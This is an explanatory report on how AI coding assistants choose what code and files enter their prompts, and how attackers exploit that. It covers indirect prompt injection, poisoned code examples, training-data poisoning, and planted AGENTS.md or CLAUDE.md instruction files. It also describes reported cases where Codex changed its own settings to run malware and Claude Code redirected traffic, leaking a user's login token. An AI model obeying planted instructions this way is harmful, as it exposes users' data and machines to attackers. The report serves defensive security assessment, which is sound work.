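# Attacker influence over what AI code assistants read: how context is selected, manipulated and defended

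## How a code assistant's prompt is filled, and what an attacker needs in order to influence it

A code assistant is a program that uses a large language model to complete, explain or change a programmer's code. The model has no direct access to the programmer's files, so each time the programmer pauses in a line or asks for a change, the assistant assembles a text called the prompt and sends it to the model, which returns text. The prompt contains the request, the product maker's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a selection of code, documentation and other material that looks relevant. Much of that material comes from other people, including colleagues, open-source developers and strangers who filed bug reports. Any of them who can predict the selection may be able to control part of the prompt, and so the code the model proposes.

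### Why an assistant has to choose

Language models work on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. *Correctness-Aware Repository Filtering Under Maximum Effective Context Window Constraints* (Mishra, 2026) reports a nearly constant 0.25 tokens per byte across 2,688 text files, or roughly one token for every four characters. The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can read in one request. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists what counts toward it: the system prompt, every message, the definitions and results of any tools, and the answer the model is writing. Anthropic's newest Claude models have a window of one million tokens, or about four megabytes of text.

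Some projects fit into four megabytes, but many do not. The Linux kernel has more than 43 million lines of code, according to the title of Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). Even at one token a line, a gross undercount, it would fill the window 43 times over. Mishra's counts for ten open-source repositories (stores of a project's files) range from about 2 million tokens for the web framework Express to 1.13 billion for the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Data files inflate these counts. In TensorFlow, 0.5% of the files hold 94% of the bytes. The counts also add up to about 1.6 billion tokens, while the same paper elsewhere puts the total before filtering at 154 million, so they are useful only for a rough sense of scale.

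Where a project does fit, sending all of it is still expensive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for that model, so a full window costs $8 per request before the model has written anything. Text cached from an earlier request costs only $0.20 per million tokens, which helps when the same files are sent repeatedly. Delay also matters. Tao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* that a tool that completes code as the programmer types has to respond quickly, while one that repairs a reported bug can take longer.

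Adding context can also lower the quality of a model's output. In a transformer, the design behind these models, every token can attend to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the result as an "attention budget" that each added token depletes. It calls the loss of accurate recall as the input grows "context rot", and describes the decline as gradual rather than sudden. *AOCI* (2026), a paper on indexing large repositories, cites a study that found the effect in 18 frontier models. It also cites an older result on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software, in which Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks with 13,000 tokens of context and 1.22% with 50,000. Claude 2 failed nearly every task at both lengths, so the result is weak evidence about today's models, but Anthropic's guidance for its current models still advises curating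 the context.

For these reasons, a product usually limits selected material to a token budget much smaller than the model's context window. If the budget is 8,000 tokens and a typical snippet takes 400, only about twenty snippets fit, so the product has to rank the project's snippets to choose which ones to include.

### How the ranking works

The assistant retrieves code and documents from an indexed collection called the knowledge base. A common way to build one is to split the repository into units that make sense on their own. *MRCoder* (2026), a method for choosing context, uses functions and classes. The retriever then scores each unit for relevance to the request.

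The oldest scores count shared words. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in both together. If the request contains "parse", "date" and "string", and a snippet contains "parse", "date" and "format", they share two of four words and score 0.5. BM25, the usual choice in search engines, refines this by giving rare words more weight, adding less for each repetition of a word, and removing the advantage long documents would get from their length. Word overlap works very well for finding an exact function name, but it misses code that does the same job under different names. A snippet that used "read", "timestamp" and "text" would score zero in the example because it shares no words with the request.

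Embeddings address that gap. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the vectors q (the request) and d (the item):

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths, so only direction affects the result, which lies between −1 and 1. For example, suppose a request is at (3, 4), snippet A at (4, 3) and snippet B at (1, 0). For A, the sum is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For B, the cosine is 3/(5×1) = 0.6, so A ranks higher. Real vectors contain many more numbers. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested open models, several of which produce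 between 768 and 4,096 numbers for each text. Many systems combine word overlap with embeddings, and some also follow the structure of the code, for instance by fetching the functions that the current one calls.

The assistant keeps the k highest-ranked items (the top-k), so an item is included when fewer than k others score higher. With k = 1 in the example above, an attacker's text has to score more than 0.96. Without snippet A, it would only have to score more than 0.6. The same planted text can therefore fail in a project full of relevant code and succeed in one with little on the subject, and an outsider who cannot see the rest of the knowledge base does not know what score the text needs.

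Many systems add a second judge. The embedding model handles the request and the item separately, which lets the assistant compute the items' vectors in advance and search them fast. A reranker reads the request and a candidate item together, catches more, and takes longer, so it sees only the retriever's best candidates. With n candidates and k final places, the whole pipeline is:

1. candidates = Retrieve(request, knowledge base, n)
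2. context = Rerank(request, candidates, k)
3. output = Generate(request, context)

*CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) uses this formulation for code, with the reranker optional. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three steps for a shopping assistant, with n = 10 and k = 5. In agentic search, the model itself issues searches and opens files over several steps, so context is selected many times in one task, and what the model reads at one step affects what it looks for next.

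### One stream of text

The model receives the system prompt, the programmer's request and the selected snippets as a single sequence of tokens, though a developer thinks of them as different things. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), like most security work, distinguishes the trusted prompt written by the system's designer from untrusted outside data, such as retrieved documents and tool results. The model has no such distinction built in. David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

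Older systems had the same problem and solved it. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares language models with the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Moving the control signals to a separate channel fixed this. Databases use parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never executes a user's input as a command. Nobody has an equivalent guarantee for language models. Developers can make attacks harder by putting markers around outside text and training models to prioritise the developers' instructions over anything inside the markers. But the markers are tokens in the same stream as the text, and David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely.

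An attacker can therefore write an instruction into material that the model will read while handling someone else's request. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named this "indirect prompt injection", because the attacker never prompts the model directly. One of the paper's first examples was code completion, where the attacker puts instructions in code that a project imports.

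### Attacks that contain no instruction

Planted text can influence a code assistant without giving it instructions, because assistants retrieve code for the model to imitate. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that downloads a log file, and the top-ranked snippet is a tidy function for that task that never checks whether the requested path leads outside the log folder. The model may well copy the omission. Gadey and colleagues study this kind of poisoned example, which is valid code that fits the task but contains a weakness chosen by the attacker and comments that falsely present the code as safe. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss such an example because it contains none.

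Training-data poisoning is a separate attack in which the attacker gets text into the data a developer uses to train the model, and training on that text changes the model's parameters. The poisoned text does not have to be in the prompt, or even still exist, when the harm occurs. An attacker can use one public repository for all of these attacks, since a company might both train on it and index it, so it helps to distinguish the attacks by where their effect is stored.

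| Attack | What the attacker plants | Where the effect is stored | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | An instruction to the model | In an item that the assistant retrieves | Deleting the item and anything the assistant saved from it |
| Poisoned example | Code or documentation to imitate, with no instruction | In an item that the assistant retrieves | Deleting the item, then checking code already written from it |
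| Training-data poisoning | Text for a training collection | In the model's parameters | Retraining or replacing the model |

The distinction between the first two rows is less clear in software than it appears in the table. Documentation is full of instructions to programmers, such as to install a package or call a particular function first. A false instruction of this kind reads as ordinary documentation and may still steer the model. The term "poisoned item" covers both rows and means any file, snippet or document that an attacker wrote or altered to change the assistant's output.

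### Three stages, multiplied

A poisoned item has to pass three stages. Ingestion means that the item is available to the assistant, because someone merged the file, installed the package or indexed the page. Selection means that the assistant chooses it for the prompt. Influence means that it changes the output. Each stage presupposes the one before, so the chance of success is a product of conditional probabilities, where the bar stands for "given":

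P(success) = P(ingestion) × P(selection | ingestion) × P(influence | ingestion and selection)

*ShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on defences, also describes the last two factors this way, making the attacker's goal for generation conditional on retrieval. Gadey and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the poisoned item is in the final context and the generated code contains the weakness the attacker chose. They add that the attack has no effect unless the victim ingests the source.

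In an example with invented numbers, an attacker has a 0.5 chance of getting a file into the knowledge base. If the file is there, a relevant request has a 0.2 chance of bringing it into the prompt. Once it is in the prompt, the model has a 0.6 chance of writing the insecure code. The attacker's overall chance of success on a relevant request is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 6%. A researcher who pastes the file straight into the prompt and counts the bad outputs will report 60%. That figure is a sound measure of influence alone, but it is ten times this attacker's overall chance.

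The 6% rate is for one request, but a file that gets in stays in, so the risk grows with the number of relevant requests. If programmers make twenty such requests, and their outcomes are independent once the file is present, the chance of at least one bad output is 0.5 × (1 − 0.88^20), or about 46%.

Yin and colleagues measured how much the stages before generation reduce the success of attacks that try to get a product into a shopping assistant's recommendations. In one attack, a fixed command in the product's description tells the model to favour the product, and the attack succeeds if the product is among the three that the assistant recommends. It succeeded for 46.0% of queries when the altered description was guaranteed a place among the ten candidates, as earlier studies had more or less assumed, but for only 17.5% when an embedding-based retriever chose the candidates. Almost all of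 the loss came before generation. The description stayed among the ten candidates for 68.0% of queries but reached the final prompt for only 25.5%, because the added command had diluted the words that made it relevant. Once the description was in the prompt, the attack succeeded about as often in both tests, at 69% with the retriever (17.5 out of 25.5) and 63% with the guaranteed place.

The rate for one of the seven attacks rose instead, from 54.5% to 59.0%. Its text tended to repeat the shopper's query, so the retriever ranked it above the low position where the easier test had fixed it. These results come from product listings and one small model, so the percentages do not carry over to code, but the dependence between the stages probably does. The wording that makes a text persuasive also changes its rank, so an assessor cannot multiply one text's selection rate by another's influence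 rate.

Chang and colleagues object to much of the earlier research on similar grounds. In some tests, the user asked about the "latest email" when the latest email was the malicious one. Others searched a collection that contained no other malicious text. In Chang and colleagues' trials on 11 standard search collections, natural queries never retrieved malicious text that hadn't been tuned for retrieval, but they usually retrieved text that the researchers had tuned.

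Showing that an attacker influenced the output also requires a comparison, because models write insecure code even without an attacker. Gadey and colleagues cite a study in which 62.07% of the C programs that models generated from neutral prompts were vulnerable, so a count of vulnerable outputs alone is weak evidence of influence. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, run each query with clean and with poisoned retrieval and keep everything else the same. They then remove the poisoned passages without replacing them. If the attacker's answer remains, the passages did not produce it.

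### What an assessor has to find out

Attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's goal is met, can refer to any of these stages or to all of them together, so a published figure means little unless the reader knows at which stage the trials began. Anyone assessing a particular assistant has to determine the factors for that assistant, and can save effort by answering the easiest questions first. For example, if no outsider can write to a source, there is no need to measure how well an outsider's text would rank there.

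1. What does the assistant put into the prompt, from which sources, by what rule and up to what budget?
2. Who can write to those sources?
3. Can an outsider work out the ranking well enough to aim at it?
4. How often does planted text reach the prompt when programmers make ordinary requests?
5. Once it is there, how often does it change the code, compared with the same request without it?
6. How do the answers change if the context window, or the token budget, gets larger?
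7. Which defences lower the rate from end to end, and what do they cost in ordinary use?

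## Finding out what a given assistant selects

A single product can contain several selectors. GitHub Copilot completes code as the programmer types, answers questions in a chat panel and runs an agent that carries out whole tasks, and it gathers context differently for each. The rules also change quickly. Cursor, a code editor built around an AI agent, dropped its search by meaning in July 2026, less than four months after GitHub added that kind of search to Copilot's coding agent. An assessor should start by writing down the product, mode and version, and treat any description more than a few months old as outdated until someone confirms it.

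### Open tabs and shared words

In 2022 a programmer took apart version 1.57 of Copilot's extension for the editor VS Code and published the findings as *copilot internals*. To complete a line, the extension took roughly these steps:

1. Gather other files in the same programming language as the current one.
2. Cut each file into overlapping windows of 60 lines.
3. Compute the Jaccard similarity between each window and the current file.
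4. Keep the best window from each file and discard the rest.
5. Put these windows on a list with the code around the cursor and a few other elements, give each element a priority, and fill the prompt from the list up to a token budget.

The post reproduces one real prompt, in which a snippet from another file takes up 2,196 of the 3,142 characters before the cursor, or 70%.

These details matter to an attacker. Each file supplied only one snippet, so an attacker who wanted two in the prompt needed two files. Long files had an advantage because only the best window in each file counted. If a 60-line window moves one line at a time, a 600-line file has 541 windows that could match, while a 60-line file has one. GitHub also varied several of the values in experiments, so two programmers with the same version could get different prompts.

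GitHub's own accounts broadly agree. GitHub (2023) calls the method "neighboring tabs" and says it processes every file open in the editor. According to GitHub (2024), completions still used the current file and the other open tabs in August 2024, when the company added C++ header files that the current file refers to directly. Before that change, a poisoned file that the programmer had not opened could not be selected, however well it matched.

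VS Code's developers announced in *Open Source AI Editor* (November 2025) that the code behind these suggestions was open source, so nobody has to take the extension apart any more. They describe the prompt as drawing on the current file, the open files and the workspace (the folders open in the editor). "The workspace" could cover almost anything in those folders, so an assessor should read the code for the installed version.

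Other editors probably work in a similar way. Ustalov, Bezzubov and colleagues (2025) write in *Challenge on Optimization of Context Collection for Code Completion* that most editors on the market rely on the files currently open. They work at JetBrains, which makes such editors, and base the claim on experience, citing no survey.

### Searching by meaning

An embedding index removes the dependence on open tabs, because every indexed file can compete. Cursor's former index is history now, but its makers described it in unusual detail. Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search*, as it stood in May 2026, and an older company description quoted in the blog entry *11th May 2025* (2025) together give these steps:

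1. Cursor split each file into functions, classes and other logical blocks, or chunks.
2. A database on Cursor's servers stored the chunks' vectors, made by the company's own embedding model, with disguised file paths and line numbers.
3. Every five minutes, the editor looked for changed files and replaced their vectors.
4. For a search, the database returned the locations of the chunks nearest to the query.
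5. The editor read those lines from the programmer's own disk and sent them on for the answer.

Stribling reports in *Securely indexing large codebases* that copies of the same codebase within an organisation were 92% alike on average, so a new user could start from a teammate's index. The server dropped any result from a file that the new user's machine could not prove it had, which kept a colleague's private files out of the new user's prompts.

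Cursor's documentation stopped listing semantic search among the agent's capabilities on 8 July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), an outside log of changes to the documentation. In *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, a forum thread started by the user Alphayellowcat, Cursor staff explained that models had become so good at text search that semantic search no longer helped in a meaningful way. Cursor no longer computes embeddings of its users' code for search.

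The company had earlier argued the opposite. Heule, Jia and Jain wrote in *Improving agent with semantic search* that semantic search significantly improved the agent's performance, and the May documentation reported a 12.5% gain in accuracy over text search alone on questions about a codebase. Staff gave no new figures in the thread. GitHub's experience fits the staff's later view somewhat better. *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reported that GitHub's new tool cut task time by 2% and left quality unchanged.

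GitHub has still kept extending the feature. GitHub (2026) reported that by early May, Copilot in VS Code could search by meaning in any workspace. VS Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace* describes how this search worked as of November 2026. GitHub builds the index for repositories it hosts, and Azure DevOps repositories have their own index. For other folders, Copilot can upload the files to GitHub if the account's policy allows it. The index covers text files of any type, so Copilot can retrieve a README or a configuration file in place of code.

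GitLab also has an embedding index. The first search in a project triggers the indexing, according to GitLab's *Semantic Code Search*, so an assessor who tests a new project may get different results from the first request than from later ones.

A change of embedding model is harder to notice than a missing settings page. GitHub announced a new embedding model for Copilot's code search and reported a 37.6% improvement in retrieval quality. A new model gives every item a new vector, so an assessor has to repeat any ranking measurements made with the old model.

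### Following the code's structure and combining sources

Sourcegraph, the maker of the assistant Cody, combines several kinds of search. Hartman (2025), in *Lessons from Building AI Coding Assistants*, describes the engine behind its chat as of February 2025. Four retrievers look for candidates:

- A keyword search finds exact and near matches.
- An embedding search finds chunks with a similar meaning.
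- A graph search follows connections in the code, for instance from a function to every place that calls it.
- A local search looks at the open files, the cursor position and recent changes.

Together, the four retrievers may return thousands of items. A reranker then scores each item separately, and the engine takes the highest-scoring ones that fit the token budget. An attacker's text needs to be returned by only one retriever, but the reranker then scores it like every other item.

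Graph search depends less on wording than the other searches do. In a code graph, each function or class is a point, and each call or reference is a line between two points. If the programmer is editing a payment function that calls a rounding function, the rounding function is one step away and becomes a candidate whatever words it contains. One team in the JetBrains competition that Ustalov and colleagues report on found the declarations that the surrounding code referred to, then ranked them by signals such as their distance in the package structure and the number of references to them. Under such a rule, a small utility that half the project calls is a candidate for many requests, so anyone who can edit it has more influence than the size of the file suggests.

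Sourcegraph was also extending its search beyond code, to material such as GitHub issues and internal wikis. Hartman lists many other sources an assistant could use, including terminal output, chats and automated test results. An assessor should ask which sources are switched on, because a vendor can add one without changing anything the programmer sees.

### Filling the budget

Which items an assistant includes depends on their length as well as their rank. In this invented example, an assistant has a budget of 4,000 tokens and eight candidate items, each with a score and a length. It starts with the highest-scoring item and adds others as long as they fit.

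| Item | Score | Tokens | Total if added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 900 | 900 | In |
| B | 0.88 | 700 | 1,600 | In |
| C | 0.83 | 1,100 | 2,700 | In |
| D | 0.79 | 600 | 3,300 | In |
| E | 0.74 | 500 | 3,800 | In |
| F | 0.71 | 400 | 4,200 | Out |
| G | 0.66 | 150 | 3,950 without F | Depends on the rule |
| H | 0.52 | 300 | 4,250 with G, without F | Out |

F does not fit because it needs 400 tokens and only 200 remain. If the assistant stops at the first item that does not fit, the prompt contains A to E. If it skips F instead, the prompt also includes G, which scores lower than F but is short enough to fit. Hartman's phrase for Sourcegraph's rule, "the top N that fit within our budget", could describe either method.

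Any of these changes would bring F in:

- F shrinks to 200 tokens and keeps its score.
- F's score rises above 0.74. F then goes ahead of E, the total reaches 3,700, and E no longer fits.
- One of the items from A to E disappears or becomes at least 200 tokens shorter.
- The budget rises to 4,200 tokens.

An attacker who wrote F controls its length and wording, though cutting words usually changes its score too. The vendor controls the budget, and the project's programmers control most of the items competing with F. F can therefore enter the prompt months later because a programmer tidied up item C.

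A different packing rule would admit F with no other change. Hartman compares the task to the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a size limit. All eight items come to 4,650 tokens, so at least 650 have to go. If value means the sum of the scores, dropping C sacrifices the least value. The other seven items total 3,550 tokens and score 5.22, against 4.82 for A to E plus G. So even someone who knew every score and length would need to know the packing rule to tell whether F reaches the prompt.

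### What the context-collection challenge found about size and order

Vendors rarely publish how many snippets they include or in what order. A competition that JetBrains ran with the model maker Mistral AI in 2025 provides some evidence on what works. Teams wrote programs that collected context from a repository to help a model fill a gap in Python or Kotlin code. Ustalov and colleagues gave the collected text to three models and compared the completions with the real code using chrF, a score from 0 to 1. chrF is the harmonic mean of the share of short character sequences in the completion that occur in the real code and the share of those in the real code that occur in the completion.

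Yusuf, Caumartin and Costa (2025), in *Beyond More Context*, tested size and order in their entry. On the 47 Python gaps of the practice round, the models scored 0.57 with no added context. Adding the two files that BM25 ranked highest raised this to 0.62, and a third and fourth file added nothing. Smaller pieces, such as single classes and functions, did better:

| BM25-ranked chunks added | Average score, Python |
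|---|---|
| 3 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.61 |

The extra chunks may have distracted the models, but truncation could also explain the drop. The competition's software cut text from the left whenever a prompt was too long, and the team's default order for files put the best match first. If the chunks were in the same order, the software cut the best ones first. The results for the separate models suggest this happened. Mellum had the smallest window, at 8,192 tokens, and its score fell from 0.69 with five chunks to 0.57 with twenty, almost back to its 0.56 with no context. Codestral had 16,000 tokens, and its score fell only from 0.69 to 0.66.

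Reversing the order, so that the best file came last and nearest to the gap, raised the best Python score for whole files from 0.62 to 0.64 but did not change the best Kotlin score. Yusuf and colleagues leave open whether order would matter if everything fitted. It helps an assessor to ask which end of an overlong prompt the product cuts, because an item can be ranked first and still never reach the model.

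In the final standings, the two leading teams scored 0.734 and 0.725 on Python, far ahead of the next at 0.644. Both had searched all the data supplied, including other versions of the same repository, and Ustalov and colleagues warn that later versions may have contained the answer. The other teams gained little over simple methods. Choosing one file by BM25 scored 0.610, and a stand-in for the "recent files" method scored 0.606. In the earlier public round, that stand-in had barely beaten a random file, by 0.517 to 0.513. Following the code's structure did not help much by itself either, since a team that looked up the definitions of nearby names tied with BM25 on Python. Most entries combined some parsing of the code with a word-overlap ranking. That combination is a reasonable first guess about how a completion tool works when its maker publishes nothing, as long as the assessor records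 it as a guess.

### Agents that search for themselves

VS Code's *Understand context in AI agents*, as of December 2026, lists seven kinds of material that can go into an agent's prompt at each step:

- the product's built-in instructions
- the user's customisations, such as files of project rules
- the current message
- the conversation so far
- editor information, such as the active file or selected text
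- anything the user has attached
- the results of tools

When a conversation approaches the limit of the window, VS Code replaces its older parts with a summary.

Most of the selection happens through the tools. If a programmer asks Copilot to add error handling to a payment service, the agent might search by meaning for payment code, then use grep, a search for exact text or patterns, to find how the project handles errors elsewhere. It might then trace who calls the payment functions and open the files that look relevant. According to VS Code's documentation on workspaces, every match from a text search becomes part of the context, even if the agent never opens the file. A planted line can therefore reach the model just by matching the search.

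In a small project, the agent can read the entire workspace into its context. When it does, selection filters out almost nothing, so for an attacker, getting a file into the project is almost the same as getting it into the prompt.

Cursor's agent now relies on text search and file reads. According to staff answers in the Alphayellowcat thread, it searches for several candidate terms in parallel, lists directories, and opens files to refine the result. A local index speeds up the search and, unlike the old index, has no limit on the number of files. One user objected that text search needs a word to start from, and guessing that word takes longer and fails more often in projects with inconsistent names. Staff replied that current models handle this well in their tests.

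Text search finds files that contain a term but doesn't score them by relevance. The model does the ranking when it chooses the search terms and decides which matches to read. Those choices can't be written down as a formula, so only records of real sessions show what the assistant selects.

The personal blog post *how ai indexes your codebase* puts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the same group, along with Codex CLI and Cline. It lists Cursor among the products that use an embedding index, which stopped being true in the summer of 2026, so an assessor should check its other entries before relying on them.

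Agents also look things up outside the project. Copilot's agent can search other GitHub repositories by meaning or by exact text, for example to see how to call a function in an upstream library. Documentation services usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between assistants and outside tools. When a service is connected to VS Code, its results enter the prompt only if the agent retrieves them. The agent chooses the service and the query, but the service ranks its own documents by a rule that the assistant's maker may not know. The assessor has to ask whoever runs the service how that ranking works.

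The published accounts differ in how much they settle:

| Product and mode | Rule on record | Basis and date | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot completions, early version | Best 60-line window per file, by shared words | Reverse engineering in *copilot internals*, 2022 | Values that GitHub varied by experiment |
| Copilot completions, current | The extension's own code | Open source since November 2025 | Whatever happens on GitHub's servers |
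| Copilot agents | Search tools, index sources and exclusions | Documentation, November 2026 | How the index scores matches and how many it returns |
| Sourcegraph chat | Four retrievers, one reranker, a token budget | Hartman, February 2025 | The size of the budget and the reranker's weights |
| Cursor's agent | Text search, then file reads | Staff answers, summer 2026 | Which terms the model will search for |

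### Whether users can see what the assistant selected

A log of actual prompts would resolve many of the open questions, but *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the seven assistants it surveyed let users view, limit or log the gathered context. The survey was groundwork for an attack and was done partly by intercepting traffic between the assistants and their models. All seven automatically drew on the file the programmer was editing, and all but Continue also used other files in the project. Copilot and Cody drew on other projects as well, while Codeium, Cursor, Replit and Tabnine did not.

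The paper appeared in July 2026, but its demonstration used Copilot versions 1.239 to 1.243, and the newest model it tested dates from April 2025. The survey probably describes products from around then, and parts of it are out of date. For example, Cursor's May 2026 documentation describes workspaces with several codebases, all available to the agent.

Users can now see, log and limit the context that Copilot's chat and agent use. VS Code's *Debug chat interactions* describes a Chat Debug view that shows the instructions, context and tool results behind each response. A separate panel keeps a log on the user's machine and can export a session as a file. By April 2024, GitHub had also made content exclusion, which keeps chosen files from informing chat answers or completions in other files, generally available to business and enterprise customers. At least for those customers, this is hard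 to reconcile with the survey's finding, even for the period the survey covers.

The finding is also too strong for Sourcegraph and Cursor. Hartman wrote in February 2025 that Sourcegraph's users could inspect the context items used for an answer. Cursor applies two lists of files to ignore, although it has removed the page that showed which files it had indexed. For Codeium, Continue, Replit and Tabnine, an assessor should repeat the check on the installed version.

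Excluding a file in VS Code does not always keep it from Copilot. A .gitignore file, which lists files for version control to leave out, keeps those files out of text search and the semantic index, but Copilot bypasses it when a file is open or has text selected. The search.exclude setting covers text search and grep, but the documentation does not say that it covers the semantic index. When a text search finds nothing, the agent receives a hint that an exclusion may be the reason. VS Code presents these settings as a way to reduce noise, and an assessor should not count them as a security barrier without testing them.

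The log must be running before the test starts because it does not capture earlier activity. Both the panel and the setting that turns it on are still provisional features. The assessor can then make ordinary requests in each mode and note which file or service each piece of context came from, and whether it was brought in by an open editor, a search match, a file read or an attachment. Material that nobody asked for by name deserves the most attention. Asking the assistant what it can search is no substitute for this test. In *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, Cursor staff warn that models often list the wrong tools and that the company changes the set from its side over time. The test should therefore be repeated after updates, and also when a vendor announces a new model or index without a new version of the editor.

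## Listing who can write to the material an assistant reads

A session log shows which files and services supplied text for a prompt, but not who wrote that text. For each source, the assessor has to find out who can write to it, who reviews changes, and how soon a change can reach a programmer's prompt. The assessor also needs to know whether the assistant always loads text from that source or only when it outranks other text.

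Text that the assistant always loads has a selection probability of about 1. In the earlier invented example, raising the selection probability from 0.2 to 1 would raise the attacker's overall chance from 6% to 30%. The influence rate would probably change too, because a model may treat a project's instructions differently from a code snippet. But an attacker who can write to always-loaded files doesn't need to know how the assistant ranks text, so these files are a sensible place to start the list.

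### Instruction files

Most coding agents look for a text file of standing instructions, such as how to run a project's tests. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes AGENTS.md as the common format for Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), Cursor and others, while Claude Code has its own file, CLAUDE.md. VS Code adds AGENTS.md to chat requests automatically, according to Prompt Security's *When Your Repo Starts Talking*. In the company's demonstration, a harmless-looking AGENTS.md made an agent email internal data to an outsider.

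Each product's loading rules determine where an attacker could put such a file. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex first reads a personal file from the user's settings folder. It then reads at most one file from each folder, from the project root down to the folder where the user started it, and stops adding files when the total reaches 32 KiB. Codex repeats this at every start, so an edit takes effect in the next session.

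Claude Code searches further up the disk. It loads CLAUDE.md from the working folder and every folder above it, according to Anthropic's documentation on project memory. CLAUDE.md files in subfolders load later, when Claude first reads or edits something there. If neither the working folder nor any folder above it has a CLAUDE.md, Claude Code reads the AGENTS.md files there instead. This fallback arrived with version 2.1.277, which dsebastien's *Claude Code Memory* dates to 18 September 2026. Since then, Claude Code may have been reading AGENTS.md files that teams wrote for Codex and forgot about.

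Suppose a programmer unpacks a project into Downloads/demo and starts an agent there, and someone has planted an AGENTS.md in Downloads. Codex ignores the planted file because it reads nothing above the project's root, or nothing outside the current folder if it finds no root. Claude Code loads the planted file unless a CLAUDE.md in one of those folders takes precedence. The personal CLAUDE.md in the user's settings folder does not stop the planted file from loading.

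Imports can make an ordinary file load in every session. A CLAUDE.md can name other files to load with it, and those files can name more, up to four steps away. If a CLAUDE.md imports the project's README, anyone who can edit the README can add text that the assistant reads in every session. Claude Code asks for approval when a project first imports files from outside the working folder, but not when it imports a README inside the folder.

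Claude Code also loads notes that Claude wrote in earlier sessions. These notes belong in the inventory even though no person writes them. An outsider can't normally edit them, but a poisoned item that influences one session might lead Claude to write a note that affects later ones.

Vaughan (2026), in *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*, observes that teams rarely scrutinize instruction files as closely as the configuration of their automated builds. Even careful reading can miss an attack. D-Central's *Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wallet-Stealing Attack Surface* describes TrapDoor, an attack campaign that the security company Socket disclosed in May 2026. The attackers used zero-width Unicode characters to hide instructions in CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules, Cursor's equivalent, so the model received text that a reviewer couldn't see.

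An instruction file can also appear without passing through the repository. NVIDIA researchers showed in April 2026 how a malicious dependency, a package that the project installs, could plant an AGENTS.md for Codex to read. Vaughan points out that the file stays until someone notices it, and that its contents survive when the agent summarises a long conversation to save space. Anyone whose code runs on the programmer's machine with permission to create files can therefore write to an instruction file.

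Loading a file does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Anthropic describes the contents of CLAUDE.md as context, not enforced configuration, and warns that Claude follows long files less reliably.

### The planted file in a Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes the clearest case from outside a laboratory. Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, stopped a customer's agent as it tried to install a known malicious package from npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, and nobody knows how the file got there.

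The other attacks in the report are Forever's own tests. Its researchers built a web page that saved an AGENTS.md into Downloads without a click, which shows one way the customer's file could have arrived. Whether such a download is silent, as Forever calls it, depends on the browser. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, relays a check by the news site BleepingComputer, which found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save the file without asking but show a notification, and that Brave asks first.

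Forever then gave the customer's file to Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Codex changed its own settings and ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless program in place of the real package. The settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders would run the attacker's command too. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports two conditions for the attack. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes one once the user has worked there. The planted file also ran to 13 KB of mundane engineering guidance, whereas Codex refused a short request to install the package.

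For Claude Code, Forever used a different file, which contained instructions to redirect the agent's traffic to another server. Claude made the change in about half the attempts, and the new server then received the user's login token. The two rates come from attacks with different files and different goals, so they are a poor basis for ranking the products.

It is less clear how many companies are exposed. Forever reports that about half its customers run an agent inside Downloads, but its summary for managers says that half is the share of companies whose employees run these assistants at all. If both figures describe the same customers, nearly every company that uses agents has someone who starts one in Downloads. That is possible, but a mistake in one of the two sentences seems more likely.

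Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. According to Cornelißen, neither company had commented as of 27 October.

### Items that someone hands to the agent

A file that a programmer attaches to a message also skips the ranking. The programmer often did not write the file and may not have read it. When a programmer attaches a log sent by a customer or a specification from a supplier, its author's text enters the prompt.

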